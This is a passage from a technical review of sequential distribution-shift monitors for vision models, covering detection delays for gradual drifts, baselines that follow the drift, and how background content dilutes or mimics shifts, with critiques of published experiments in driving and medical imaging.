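Finally, the operator fixes every setting and runs the monitor once on the test drives. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one false alarm a week, the operator needs three weeks of quiet video with no alarms. If an alarm occurs and the operator adjusts the threshold in response, that video becomes tuning data, and the next test needs new video.

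## Why are gradual shifts detected late?

Most of the delays calculated so far are for a distribution that changes abruptly between one image and the next. Dusk, dirt on a lens or an ageing sensor changes it gradually, so the first changed images provide almost no evidence of a shift.

### How evidence builds up during a drift

Suppose that ordinary scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that from some frame onwards the mean rises by $c$ standard deviations per frame. The $i$th frame after the onset then has mean $ci$. A monitor that knows this profile gains $(ci)^2/2$ from that frame on average, as it would from a sudden shift of the same size. Over $n$ frames the gains add up to

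$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(ci)^2}{2}\approx\frac{c^2n^3}{6},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{delay}\approx\Big(\frac{6h}{c^2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

With $h=9.21$, which gives an ARL of at least 10,000 frames, a drift of $c=0.01$ takes about 82 frames to detect and a drift of $c=0.001$ takes about 381. Each delay is three times as long as the delay for a sudden shift of the size the drift has reached by the time of the alarm.

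The threshold affects the delay less for gradual shifts than for sudden ones, because the delay grows only with the cube root of the threshold. Raising $h$ to 14.36, for one false alarm a day, lengthens the two delays by 16%, to 95 and 442 frames. The same change lengthens the delay for a sudden shift by 56%.

A CUSUM designed for drift can't use Page's one-number recursion. Each possible onset predicts a different mean for the next frame, so the candidates no longer all gain the same amount. Fortunately, an ordinary CUSUM built for a fixed shift $d$ does nearly as well. Its sum starts to rise once the drift passes $d/2$, at frame $d/(2c)$, and then rises faster and faster:

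$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{d}{2c}+\sqrt{\frac{2h}{dc}}.$$

The best choice is $d=(2hc)^{1/3}$, which gives a delay only 4% longer than knowing the whole profile. For $c=0.001$ that means $d=0.26$ and a delay of 396 frames. With $d=1$, the delay would be 636 frames. (This formula ignores random fluctuations, which tend to bring the alarm forward.)

Real drifts can be much slower. If dusk moves a score by two standard deviations over an hour of video at 20 frames a second, $c$ is about 0.000028. At one false alarm a day, the cube-root formula gives a detection delay of about 4,800 frames, or four minutes, by which time the score has moved by 0.13 standard deviations. An estimate of the ordinary mean from 100 reference images is typically off by nearly that much. With 100 reference images, the conditional method's taxed bet, which accounts for this uncertainty, gains nothing on average until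 the shift passes 0.49 standard deviations, almost 15 minutes into dusk.

### When does the delay start?

For a sudden shift, the delay starts at the change. For a drift, somebody has to choose between the frame where it begins and the frame where it starts to do harm, and the choice can turn a late alarm into an early one. Suppose that a model becomes unreliable once its scores have moved by half a standard deviation. With $h=9.21$, the formula gives:

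| Drift per frame | Frames from onset to alarm | Shift at the alarm | Frames from onset to harm | Alarm relative to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 | 50 | 32 frames late |
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 | 500 | 119 frames early |
| 0.0001 | 1,768 | 0.18 | 5,000 | 3,232 frames early |

A slower drift takes longer to detect after it begins, but the shift is smaller when the alarm goes off. Very slow drifts are therefore not the most dangerous, as long as the monitor's model of ordinary images is accurate enough to detect a small shift.

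Published delays are measured from different starting points. In the braking experiment, delays were about 18 frames when counted from the frame where the rain exceeded the training range. Counting from the frame where the rain began to increase would have added 20 to 80 frames.

The point at which a gradual shift becomes harmful is also hard to predict, because performance can fall abruptly while the images change smoothly. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, compare this to a bolt that loosens slowly but keeps working until it falls out. They use the comparison to argue for monitoring the inputs, since task performance would show no problem until the failure.

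### Baselines that follow the drift

A growing reference set takes in drifting images as well as ordinary ones. If $N$ ordinary frames came before the drift and $k$ drifting ones have followed, the newest frame's mean exceeds the average of the comparison group by about

$$ck\,\frac{N+k/2}{N+k}.$$

At first this equals the whole shift $ck$, but as the drift continues it approaches $ck/2$. A steady drift therefore stays visible, though it looks smaller than it is. If the drift levels off, changed images keep entering the comparison group, and the remaining evidence fades as it does after a sudden shift.

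A baseline that uses only recent frames is much riskier. If the score drifts steadily by $c$ per frame, the average of the last $w$ scores lags behind it by only $cw/2$, however long the drift lasts. Suppose a CUSUM has an allowance of 0.25 and compares each score with the average of the last 1,000. If the drift is slower than 0.0005 per frame, the gap between the score and the average stays below the allowance, even though the score can move by nearly 36 standard deviations in an hour. Only a chance run of high scores would then raise an alarm.

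Sometimes the designer wants the baseline to follow the drift. The wheel-coating monitor of Tout and colleagues fits a curve to recent scores to remove the effect of slow, harmless changes in lighting. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a 2025 martingale method by Prinster and colleagues that detects change points and adapts to changes in the inputs. An operator who uses an adaptive baseline but also wants to detect slow drift could run a second monitor with a fixed reference set.

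### A rising share of shifted images

A stream can also change gradually because more and more of its images come from a new source, while the rest stay ordinary. If a small share $q$ of the images is new, the average evidence per image is about $q^2\chi^2/2$, where

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{f_{\text{new}}(x)}{f_{\text{before}}(x)}-1\Big)^2\right]$$

measures how much the new images' scores differ from ordinary ones. If the share rises by $r$ per image, the cube-root formula applies again, with $r\chi$ in place of $c$.

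For example, suppose 10% of a camera's frames are normally dark, and a fault blackens a share of frames that grows by 0.1 percentage points per frame. Here $\chi=3$, and the formula gives 183 frames for $h=9.21$. Adding up the exact evidence gives 201 frames, because the formula assumes a small share and the fault affects 20% of frames by then.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated a radiology clinic that receives 100 images a day for 60 days, with a growing share of unsuitable images. A network turned each image into a list of features, and the image's score was the cosine similarity between those features and the average features of ordinary images. The monitors tracked the daily average score.

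The paper compares CUSUM with a three-sigma chart, which raises an alarm when a day's average is more than three standard deviations from its usual value. In the first 30 days, 0–1% of the images were unsuitable. According to the abstract, the share in a stream of chest X-rays then rose to 3–5%, and the monitor detected the rise within two days. The body of the paper gives those figures for CT scans, where the unsuitable images were slices in the wrong orientation. For chest X-rays, it gives a rise to 2–4% and a delay of one day.

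In both cases the share jumped overnight, so the experiment tested a small sudden shift rather than a gradual one. The shift was also fairly easy to detect. If a monitor recognised every unsuitable image among the chest X-rays, its daily count would rise from about 0.5 to 3. By the usual KL calculation, a count-based CUSUM with an ARL of one year would detect that rise in about two days.

The CUSUM results depend on the allowance $k$. The paper gives the delays below. The last column is an estimate from Siegmund's approximation. It assumes a threshold of four standard deviations, which the paper calls common, and alarms for shifts in either direction.

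| Allowance $k$ | Delay, CT (days) | Delay, chest X-rays (days) | Estimated days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 39 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 169 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | about 1,000 |

The fastest setting would thus raise a false alarm about once every three weeks. Zamzmi and colleagues report no false alarms at any setting, but they had only 30 days without a shift, and the fastest setting would have about a 20–25% chance of raising no false alarms in that time. Their text also gives a one-day delay for chest X-rays at $k=0.50$, but their table gives two days.

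The three-sigma chart raised one alarm on the CT stream, on day 37, and none on the chest X-rays. These results are hard to compare with CUSUM's. For CUSUM to reach four standard deviations on the second shifted day, the daily average would have to move by about two standard deviations. A shift that large should cross a three-sigma limit on about five of the 30 shifted days. The two charts may have used different standard deviations, since the standard deviation for an average of 100 independent images is only a tenth of that for a single image.

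The choice of features mattered more than the choice of chart. On CT scans, three-sigma limits on single images caught 1.4% of the wrong slices when the features came from an autoencoder, and 98% when they came from a network trained on labelled examples of right and wrong slices. A clinic rarely has labelled examples of a shift before it happens. The chest X-ray test was more realistic in this respect because its networks were trained only on chest X-rays. In that test, even the autoencoder caught 92% of the other images.

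A third simulation mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones, again raising their share to 3–5%. CUSUM detected the change quickly but raised several false alarms beforehand. Zamzmi and colleagues attribute these partly to teenagers whose X-rays resemble those of adults. This resemblance would make the shift harder to detect, but it doesn't explain alarms in a month when nearly all the patients were adults. Noisy scores seem a more likely cause, since their single-image test classified about 11% of adult X-rays as unusual.

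A gradual rise would have taken much longer to detect. If the final share moves the daily average by two standard deviations, a CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and a threshold of four detects a sudden jump in about three days. If the share instead rises evenly over 30 days, the formula for a fixed-shift CUSUM gives a detection delay of about 18 days.

### Guessing which image is newer

Luo and colleagues designed a martingale method specifically for gradual shifts, for use on robots that repeat a task, such as aircraft taxiing to a runway. The method takes one image from each repetition, or episode, pairs it with a random image from a held-back set of older ones, and shuffles the two. A neural network then predicts which is newer. If the images are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the newer one, so no network can be right more than half the time on average.

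A gambler bets that the network will guess correctly. A correct guess multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 100, which keeps the probability of a false alarm (PFA) to at most 1%. The new image is then added to the network's training data, and the network learns a little more about how recent images differ from old ones. The held-back set stays fixed. Each update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

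This bet is large, so the log-wealth grows only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. Even a perfect network needs 13 episodes to raise an alarm.

The main test used 1,000 taxiing sequences from the X-Plane flight simulator. The network trained on images from 8 am to 5 pm, and the monitor then received images from 5 pm to 10 pm in order. The table gives the results of 100 trials. Both conformal martingales scored images by their distance to the nearest earlier image, one using raw pixels and the other using features from a pretrained network.

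| Method | Average delay (episodes) | Missed | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal martingale, network features | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30 pm |
| Conformal martingale, raw pixels | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25 pm |

A vision-based controller trained on morning images consistently ran off the runway after about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction raised an alarm 68 minutes before that time, but the raw-pixel martingale did not raise one until 65 minutes after it.

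The claimed speed-up of "up to 11x" compares recency prediction's detection delay of 14.45 with the delay of 161.18 for a martingale that uses distances between raw pixels. Those distances are a poor score for images this large, which have 216,000 pixel values each. Recency prediction was 2.6 times as fast as the martingale with network features.

The average delay of 14.45 episodes is also close to the minimum of 13, even though images from just after 5 pm look much like earlier ones. The network had probably learned the trend in advance, because its training pairs came from different times of day and evening continues the change from morning to afternoon. When the shift was a camera knocked slightly askew, a change unlike any in the training images, the average delay rose to 21.8 episodes. The method again detected the shift in all 100 trials.

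Corrupting CIFAR-10 images also produces a sudden and unfamiliar shift. Recency prediction took 59 images on average to detect it, compared with 79 for the martingale with network features. It was the fastest method for nine of the 15 corruptions. Its worst case was JPEG compression, with a delay of 316 images compared with 36.

Luo and colleagues also tested a real robot that floats on a granite table and uses a camera to steer towards a docking target. After 30 ordinary episodes, they stuck one more white strip over the target after each run to imitate paint chipping off with every docking. The monitor raised an alarm at episode 21 of this second phase, and the robot failed to reach the target at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure. This was a single sequence, so it shows that an early warning is possible but not how often to expect one.

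On 300 simulated sequences without a shift, recency prediction raised two false alarms, or 0.67%. The 95% confidence interval extends to 2.4%, so the test can't confirm the 1% bound. The proof of that bound also assumes the guesses are independent coin tosses, but reusing a held-back set makes them dependent, as any fixed reference set would. With the 213 held-back images of the taxiing test, this typically changes the chance of a correct guess by about two percentage points, which is too little to make such a large bet profitable on ordinary images.

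In all of these tests, the shift began with the first deployed episode. When there is no shift, the bet loses an average of 0.12 in log-wealth per episode, so after 1,000 such episodes even a perfect network would need about 316 correct guesses to recover the losses. The published method has no restarts, but they would solve this problem as they do for other martingales.

The limit of one frame per taxiing run is harder to remove, because frames from the same run resemble each other. The method therefore can't react to an emergency within a run. The warning at 5:12 pm also depended on frequent traffic, with a simulated run about every 50 seconds. An airport would need a run at least every six minutes to collect 13 frames between 5 pm and the failure at 6:20 pm, so the method suits a fleet of aircraft better than a single aircraft.

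### Repeated tests or one sequential test?

Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, argue against using sequential hypothesis tests for this problem. They say such tests apply only if all the deployment data are shifted, whereas a real shift may begin late or grow slowly. They add that a monitor with a bound on false alarms over the whole run can't guarantee to detect a shift that comes later. They therefore repeat an ordinary test on a moving window and limit the chance of a false alarm at each check rather than over the whole run.

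Their method also trains a network during deployment to distinguish new images from training images. It tests the network on each image before training it on that image, so that the measured accuracy isn't inflated by labels the network has already learned. At every check, the method calculates an exact confidence interval for the network's accuracy over the window and reports a shift if the interval excludes 50%.

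In the experiments, each check followed a batch of ten new images, and the window covered ten batches. The network therefore made 200 guesses, one for each of the 100 images in the window and one for each of 100 training images. At a significance level of 1%, at least 119 guesses had to be right for the check to detect a shift.

In the gradual tests on ImageNet, the share of shifted images rose in steps from 0% to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In streams of 10,000 photographs with added blur, noise or other distortions, the repeated test reached an 80% detection rate 2,060 to 2,100 images after the onset of the shift. A conformal martingale needed 4,070 to 4,090 images, and a version of Wald's sequential test never reached that rate.

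These delays reflect the steps more than the speed of the methods. The share of shifted images rose every 2,000 images, so the repeated test detected the shift just after the share reached 40%, and the martingale just after it reached 60%. At a share of 20%, even a network that recognised every shifted image would pass the check only about 64% of the time. A longer window could have made the 20% step detectable.

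The comparison with sequential tests was also somewhat unfair. Jang and colleagues set up Wald's test to detect an accuracy of 70%, so its evidence grows only when accuracy is above 60%. At a share of 20%, 60% is the best any network can achieve. The martingale's false-positive rate was about 0.2% per check and the repeated test's was about 0.9%, so the martingale's threshold was stricter.

Limiting the false alarm rate per check still allows many false alarms on a long stream. With a check every ten images at 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.9% means about 65 positive checks per hour of video without a shift, most of them in clusters. Jang and colleagues consider their false alarms manageable and note that lowering the significance level over time would bound false alarms over the whole run.

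Restarted bets are a more direct answer to the argument about late shifts, since they bound the PFA and still detect a late shift with little extra delay. Training a classifier during deployment doesn't require repeated tests either. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) instead bets on a classifier's predictions, which bounds the PFA, and extends this guarantee to data whose distribution drifts.

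Liu and colleagues tested restarts on simulated drifting scores, with 2,000 reference scores and a PFA target of 5%. The table lists median delays over 100 runs alongside the cube-root formula's predictions at the matching threshold, $h=\ln 20=3.0$.

| Drift per frame | Formula | Restarted portfolio, no quiet period | Restarted portfolio, 4,000 quiet frames | Conditional method, 4,000 quiet frames | Growing reference set, 4,000 quiet frames |
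|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 43 | 65 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| 0.03 | 27 | 41 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 31 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

When the drift starts immediately, the restarted portfolio takes about 50% to 60% longer than the formula gives, because it is not given the profile and must allow for errors in the reference set. When the drift starts after 4,000 frames, the portfolio is two to nearly three times as fast as the conditional method. For the slowest drift, starting immediately, it took 65 frames, compared with 76 for the best constant bet chosen in hindsight. That constant bet was too large for the small shifts at the start, while the portfolio increased its bet as the evidence grew.

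The delay theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that the distribution stays fixed after the change, so the only evidence on drifts is this simulation. The simulated drifts are also fast for a camera stream. At 20 frames a second, even the slowest one moves the score by one standard deviation in 3.3 seconds, about 500 times as fast as the dusk in the earlier example.

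## When does background content hide a shift or cause a false alarm?

A shift may affect only part of the picture. If mud covers a quarter of a camera's lens, the rest of each frame looks as it always did, and a score that averages over all pixels mixes the two. Suppose that mud over the whole lens would raise the average reconstruction error by one standard deviation of its ordinary frame-to-frame variation. Mud over a fraction $f$ of the lens then raises it by only $f$ standard deviations. For independent Gaussian scores and a CUSUM built for the true shift, the $h/\mathrm{KL}$ formula gives

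$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{h}{f^2/2}=\frac{2h}{f^2}.$$

With $h=9.21$, the delays are:

| Share of the frame that changes | Shift (standard deviations) | Delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 18 |
| Half | 0.5 | 74 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 295 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 184,000 |

The last delay is more than two and a half hours at 20 frames a second, even if the monitor uses the exact ordinary average. An average estimated from 2,040 reference frames is typically off by 0.022 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the shift.

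The table also assumes that the mud adds the same error to every pixel it covers and doesn't change the spread of the scores. Thick mud might add ten times as much error per pixel as a thin film. Thick mud on a tenth of the lens would then move the average as far as a thin film over the whole lens.

How much would a monitor gain by watching only the muddy area? That depends on the background. Suppose that the average error in the affected area has a standard deviation of $r$, that the average error in the rest has a standard deviation of $b$, and that the two vary independently. The whole-frame score then takes

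$$1+\left(\frac{(1-f)\,b}{f\,r}\right)^2$$

times as long as a score computed on the affected area alone. For a quarter of the frame and equal variation, that is ten times as long, or 184 frames instead of 18. If passing trees and buildings make the background vary twice as much as the affected area, it is 37 times as long. The unchanged pixels therefore do more than shrink the average shift. They also add noise of their own.

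### What no later test can recover

A better threshold or a cleverer bet can't restore information that is missing from the score. The general statement is the data-processing inequality:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{scores after}\,\|\,\text{scores before})\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{images after}\,\|\,\text{images before}).$$

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a version of this inequality for conformal monitoring. They rank a changed image's score against the full pre-change distribution, which a very large reference set would approximate, and show that the ranks diverge from uniform by exactly the left-hand side. Any loss therefore comes from reducing the image to a score, and ranking adds none. The two sides are equal only if the score determines the likelihood ratio.

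Reducing each image to a score loses the average divergence that remains among images with the same score. Suppose that a frame has two halves whose errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that a shift raises the error in the left half by 1. The pair of errors has a KL divergence of 0.5, which gives a delay of 18 frames. Their average has a divergence of 0.25, which gives a delay of 37 frames. The other 0.25 is in the difference between the halves. A monitor has to store both errors to use it, because no window or betting function can recover the difference from the average.

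One remedy is to keep several local scores. Suppose a designer divides the frame into 16 patches that vary independently and runs a CUSUM on each. Raising the threshold by $\ln 16=2.8$ keeps the same guaranteed ARL. A shift of one standard deviation in a single patch, which mud on the lens might cause, then takes about 24 frames to detect, compared with 295 for a CUSUM on the average. But if every patch shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, as thin haze might cause, a CUSUM on the average detects it in 18 frames, while each local CUSUM needs about 383, although the fastest of the 16 would finish sooner.

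Keeping all the information isn't always desirable. The likelihood ratio between old and new images responds to every difference between them, so it would react to a new row of trees as readily as to a failing sensor. To separate content from background, the designer of a score has to choose which differences to discard.

### A road sign in acceptable weather

The opposite error can occur when a small, harmless object moves a whole-frame score, as the speed-limit sign did in the braking experiment of Cai and Koutsoukos. The sign raised the running statistic until the car had passed it. Squaring the error at each pixel gives small, badly reconstructed objects a large influence. Suppose the sign fills 1% of the frame and the reconstruction misses its brightness by ten times the usual error. Each of the sign's pixels then contributes 100 times the usual squared error, so the frame's total roughly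 doubles. Light rain that raised every pixel's squared error by 20% would increase the total only a fifth as much.

The sign probably didn't cause an alarm at the published threshold, since none of the acceptable-weather runs had a false alarm with the settings used for that run. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that more training data can't remove such episodes entirely, because some novelty will always remain, so the detector has to tolerate brief ones.

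Their one-class detector reacted less to the sign, which they attribute to its sliding window. That detector also used a different score, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the window or the score made the difference. The comparison is also based on a single run, so we can't use it to estimate how often signs interfere with detection.

### Separate variables for rain and brightness

Ramakrishna and colleagues tried to give the monitor a separate number for each feature of the scene. They used a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty, β, on the information in its code. The code consists of latent variables, each described by a mean and a spread. Ideally, each variable would respond to only one feature, such as rain or brightness, a property called disentanglement. They aimed for partial disentanglement, in which a few variables carry most of the information about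 the scene.

The training images came from eight scenes in CARLA. The researchers chose β and the number of variables by maximising the mutual information gap, which is the difference between how much information the best and second-best variables have about a feature, divided by the feature's entropy. The best network had 30 variables and a gap of 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by this measure it hardly disentangled the features.

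The next step was to find the variables that changed most between scenes with different rain or brightness. Variable 2 became the indicator for rain and variable 25 the indicator for brightness. These are their variances in the two groups of scenes:

| Latent variable | Scenes with different rain | Scenes with different brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (rain indicator) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 (brightness indicator) | 0.06 | 0.16 |

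The rain indicator was almost as sensitive to brightness as to rain. But in the test with increased brightness, its monitor's value changed only slightly and stayed below the threshold.

The main monitor used five variables and scored each image by the average KL divergence between each variable's distribution for that image and a standard normal distribution. Otherwise it resembled the braking monitors, with p-values from 2,000 reference images, a martingale over the last 20 frames and a CUSUM on the martingale's logarithm. Separate monitors tracked the two indicators.

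Using five variables instead of all of them reduced a form of dilution. In three comparisons between networks with the same settings, it raised the F1 score, which combines false and missed detections into one percentage, from 86% to 96%, from 69% to 85% and from 90% to 95%. In the first comparison, however, sensitivity to the harder of the two features fell from 73% to 63%. The dropped variables probably carried some useful information about that feature.

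This study measured detection delay in a stream. The simulated car sent 13 frames a second, and each test scene changed abruptly after two seconds. Rain rose from 40 to 60 on CARLA's scale and brightness from 25 to 60, both past the training limit of 50. Each detector ran 20 times on each scene.

| Monitor | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|
| Five latent variables | 12.6 |
| Rain or brightness indicator | 11.5 |
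| One-class network | 11.0 |
| Reconstruction error | 13.0 |

Separating the features made little difference to how quickly the monitors detected the shift. The researchers tuned the thresholds by hand on trial runs and reported no average run length for any monitor, so differences of one or two frames in delay could come from the thresholds alone.

The rain and brightness indicators helped explain the alarm. One scene used a new road with unfamiliar buildings and traffic lights, while rain and brightness stayed within their training ranges. The main monitor raised an alarm immediately, and both indicators stayed below their thresholds. An operator who cared only about weather could have dismissed the alarm, but would have known only that neither rain nor brightness caused it, and the cause could still have been a hardware fault.

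The paper reports a precision of 46% for its method on the new road, compared with roughly 1% for the other detectors. But the formula the paper gives for precision is the one normally used for recall. If the formula is right and the name is wrong, the method recognised fewer than half of the relevant frames.

A further test looked for changes relative to recent frames by applying a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.75 to a moving average of the last 20 scores. It detected a jump in brightness after 11 frames. But the CUSUM compares the moving average with the fixed allowance, not with earlier frames, so a change between two levels below 0.75 would leave the sum at zero.

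Detection was harder in real street scenes. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained another β-VAE on scenes from nuImages, a set of driving photographs taken at two per second. The training scenes contained both pedestrians and traffic, and the shifted scene lacked one or the other. The main monitor missed the first five of 70 shifted images, and the pedestrian indicator missed the first nine, a delay of 4.5 seconds. The researchers attribute the slow growth of the indicators' martingales to background details such as sun glare, trees and traffic lights. The traffic indicator also reacted wrongly to two of the 30 ordinary images, perhaps because a vehicle blended into its surroundings. These results are preliminary because they come from one short sequence of each kind.

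The method also needs labelled scenes in which one feature varies while the others stay roughly constant. It can't be used to choose an indicator for a fault that doesn't appear in the training data.

### Watching motion instead of scenery

Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, question whether selected latent variables stay informative, because a variable could drop out of the most informative group when they trained the same architecture on different data. They also argue that new scenery would trigger many alarms unrelated to safety. A drive from town into the countryside changes almost every pixel, but a car's designers may not want to count it as a shift.

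Their alternative relies on the fact that the space around the car matters most in driving. They compute optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames, and feed its horizontal and vertical components to separate encoders. Distant scenery produces little flow, so it largely disappears from the input. The method treats an image as strange when the encoders' latent distributions are far from those expected for ordinary motion.

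One version of the detector learns the expected distribution of latent variables from ordinary drives in the training data, instead of assuming a standard normal distribution. This raised the F1 score by 8% on average on Synthia, a set of simulated drives. Image complexity also affects detection. An autoencoder trained on photographs of everyday objects can fail to flag pictures of house numbers, because simple images are easy to reconstruct. Fog and darkness similarly simplify road scenes. Correcting reconstruction scores by comparing each image's complexity with that of the training images improved the F1 score for fog and darkness by up to 8%.

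For unusual motion, Feng and colleagues report an F1 score 42% better than earlier methods. When they tested the detector on driving data from a different source, its AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shifted example is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The detector looks at short video sequences, but these figures measure separation, not how long it takes to raise an alarm after a change.

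A flow-based score misses changes that don't affect motion, such as a lens that slowly turns yellow or an unfamiliar vehicle that moves like any other. It can also register flickering light as movement, because optical flow methods assume that each point keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next.

Lao and Sundaramoorthi, in *Quickest Moving Object Detection*, put the distinction between object and background into the likelihood ratio itself. Before the change, the background's motion explains how every pixel moves between frames. Afterwards, some region $R$ has its own motion. If $e_0(x)$ is the scaled prediction error at pixel $x$ under the background's motion and $e_1(x)$ the error under the object's, the evidence from one pair of frames is roughly

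$$\sum_{x\in R}\big(e_0(x)-e_1(x)\big).$$

Pixels outside $R$ have the same error under both explanations, so their errors cancel. The background then adds neither evidence nor noise, and it no longer dilutes the signal.

The monitor has to search over regions, motions and possible start times, so it can't use CUSUM's one-number recursion and the computation is much harder. The search will also find regions in pure noise that seem to move separately, but a prior on the region's shape can penalise implausible ones. Unlike most work on backgrounds, this method explicitly aims for the shortest delay at a given false-alarm rate, and its evaluation on video uses that standard. However, it detects moving objects, and fog or a failing sensor may not produce any.

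### Should the monitor look where the model looks?

A simpler idea is to weight each pixel's error by its importance to the deployed model. A saliency map supplies the weights by estimating how strongly the model's output depends on each pixel. Suppose again that the important area and the rest vary independently and equally, and that a shift of one standard deviation occurs in the important area. The delay depends on how much of the total weight the map puts there:

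| Weight on the important area | Delay, shift inside it | Delay, same shift outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 184 | 20 |
| 50% | 37 | 37 |
| 75% | 20 | 184 |

By this calculation, even a rough map gives most of the possible gain, as long as the shift occurs in regions the map weights heavily. But the map comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt. If the model ignores a child at the edge of the road, the map also gives those pixels little weight.

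There is experimental evidence that a model's region of interest affects which artefacts a detector finds, although this evidence concerns appearance, not saliency weights. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a foreign object is easier to detect when it resembles the region the model uses for its task. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

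The study covers 40 detection methods, three network architectures and seven benchmarks. In the largest part, the researchers trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts, then added photographs that contained them. They sorted the marks and charts by how closely their colour matched the average lesion. To check that colour was responsible, they also digitally recoloured the charts, turning red ones black and green, blue, black and grey ones lesion-coloured.

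Most methods detected lesion-coloured artefacts better than artefacts of other colours. On the real photographs, the average AUROC was lower for other colours by 7.1 percentage points for scores that used a network's internal features, and by 1.5 points for scores that used its output or the last layer before the output. The Mahalanobis distance, a popular feature-based score, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

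A test on chest X-rays gives more direct evidence that the region of interest matters. Anthony and colleagues trained models to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and then added small squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When they retrained the models on images with darkened hearts, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

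They attribute the drops for feature-based scores to colour changes lying mostly along directions in which the network's features already vary a lot. Scores such as the Mahalanobis distance give less weight to those directions, so a large colour change has little effect on the score. This can't fully explain the drops, because some detectors trained separately from the classifier showed similar ones, including the one-class type used in the braking experiment. Only a diffusion model scored by squared reconstruction error showed no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks.

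These results all concern single images, but they can be roughly converted to detection delays in a stream. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, a shift of $d$ standard deviations gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. A nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of about 86% for lesion-coloured ink and 70% for other colours, which correspond to shifts of about 1.5 and 0.75 standard deviations. If every image after a change contained ink, a CUSUM with $h=9.21$ would need about 8 images to detect lesion-coloured ink and 33 to detect other colours.

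The effect can be worse than a delay. On photographs of metal nuts, the same type of score had an AUROC of 71% for ink of a similar colour and 37% for other ink. A value below 50% means the marked nuts tended to score lower than unmarked ones, so a monitor that waits for high scores would become less likely to raise an alarm. There were only 16 marked images of nuts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

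Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. Randomly changing colours during training had mixed results, and the strongest version lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to artefact colour worked more consistently. They found those directions using colour charts, and removing them also reduced the gap for ink. An operator would need examples of some artefact in several colours before using this method, and removing the directions discards any other information they carry.

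### One test per object

Another way to keep the background out of the score is to test each detected object separately. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) does this with a method called PLUM. An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a known class, even when the object belongs to none of them. PLUM averages the network's features inside the box and measures their distance to the nearest class average. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence, but PLUM ranked it among the most unusual 0.2% of comparable boxes.

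Small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the image score differently from other objects even when they belong to known classes, so PLUM ranks each box only against ordinary boxes of similar size and with the same contact with the edge. If those boxes are exchangeable with the new box, a cutoff of 1% flags at most 1% of ordinary boxes in each group.

Mixing groups can hide a difference. In the paper's example, ordinary small boxes have an average distance of 10 and ordinary large boxes an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown objects in either group score 2 higher. The AUROC is 92% within each group but falls to 71% with one ranking for all boxes, because half of the comparisons are between a small box and a large one and depend almost entirely on size. The same could happen in a monitor that ranks night frames against a reference set taken mostly in daylight.

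Lee and colleagues also propose a check for background effects. They compare the scores of boxes that contain no object, some from images with known objects and some from images with unknown ones. If the background doesn't affect the score, the AUROC for these empty boxes should be 50%. A clear departure from 50% means that the score separates the two sets of images by background alone.

With a detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, PLUM's AUROC was 95.1% and 97.5% on two sets of unknown objects. These results are again for single images. PLUM can't test an object if the detector draws no box around it, and haze or a broken sensor may leave too few boxes to test. Background also still has some effect, because the features inside a box depend partly on the pixels around it.

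Turning these tests into an alarm for a stream would take more work. If each frame has ten ordinary boxes, a cutoff of 1% produces about two false flags a second at 20 frames a second. A gambler could instead multiply the wealth once per frame by the average of the ten boxes' betting factors, which keeps the bet fair just as averaging over the frames of a scene does. But averaging again dilutes the evidence from a single strange box. With the power bet at $\varepsilon=0.5$, a strange box with a p-value of 0.01 has a factor of 5, while the average over ten boxes is only about 1.4. The wealth would take roughly 14 such frames to pass 100, compared with three if the gambler bet on that box alone. An ordinary car with an unusual paint job could also cause the same alarm by staying in view for 14 frames.

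## Does an alarm mean that the model is failing?

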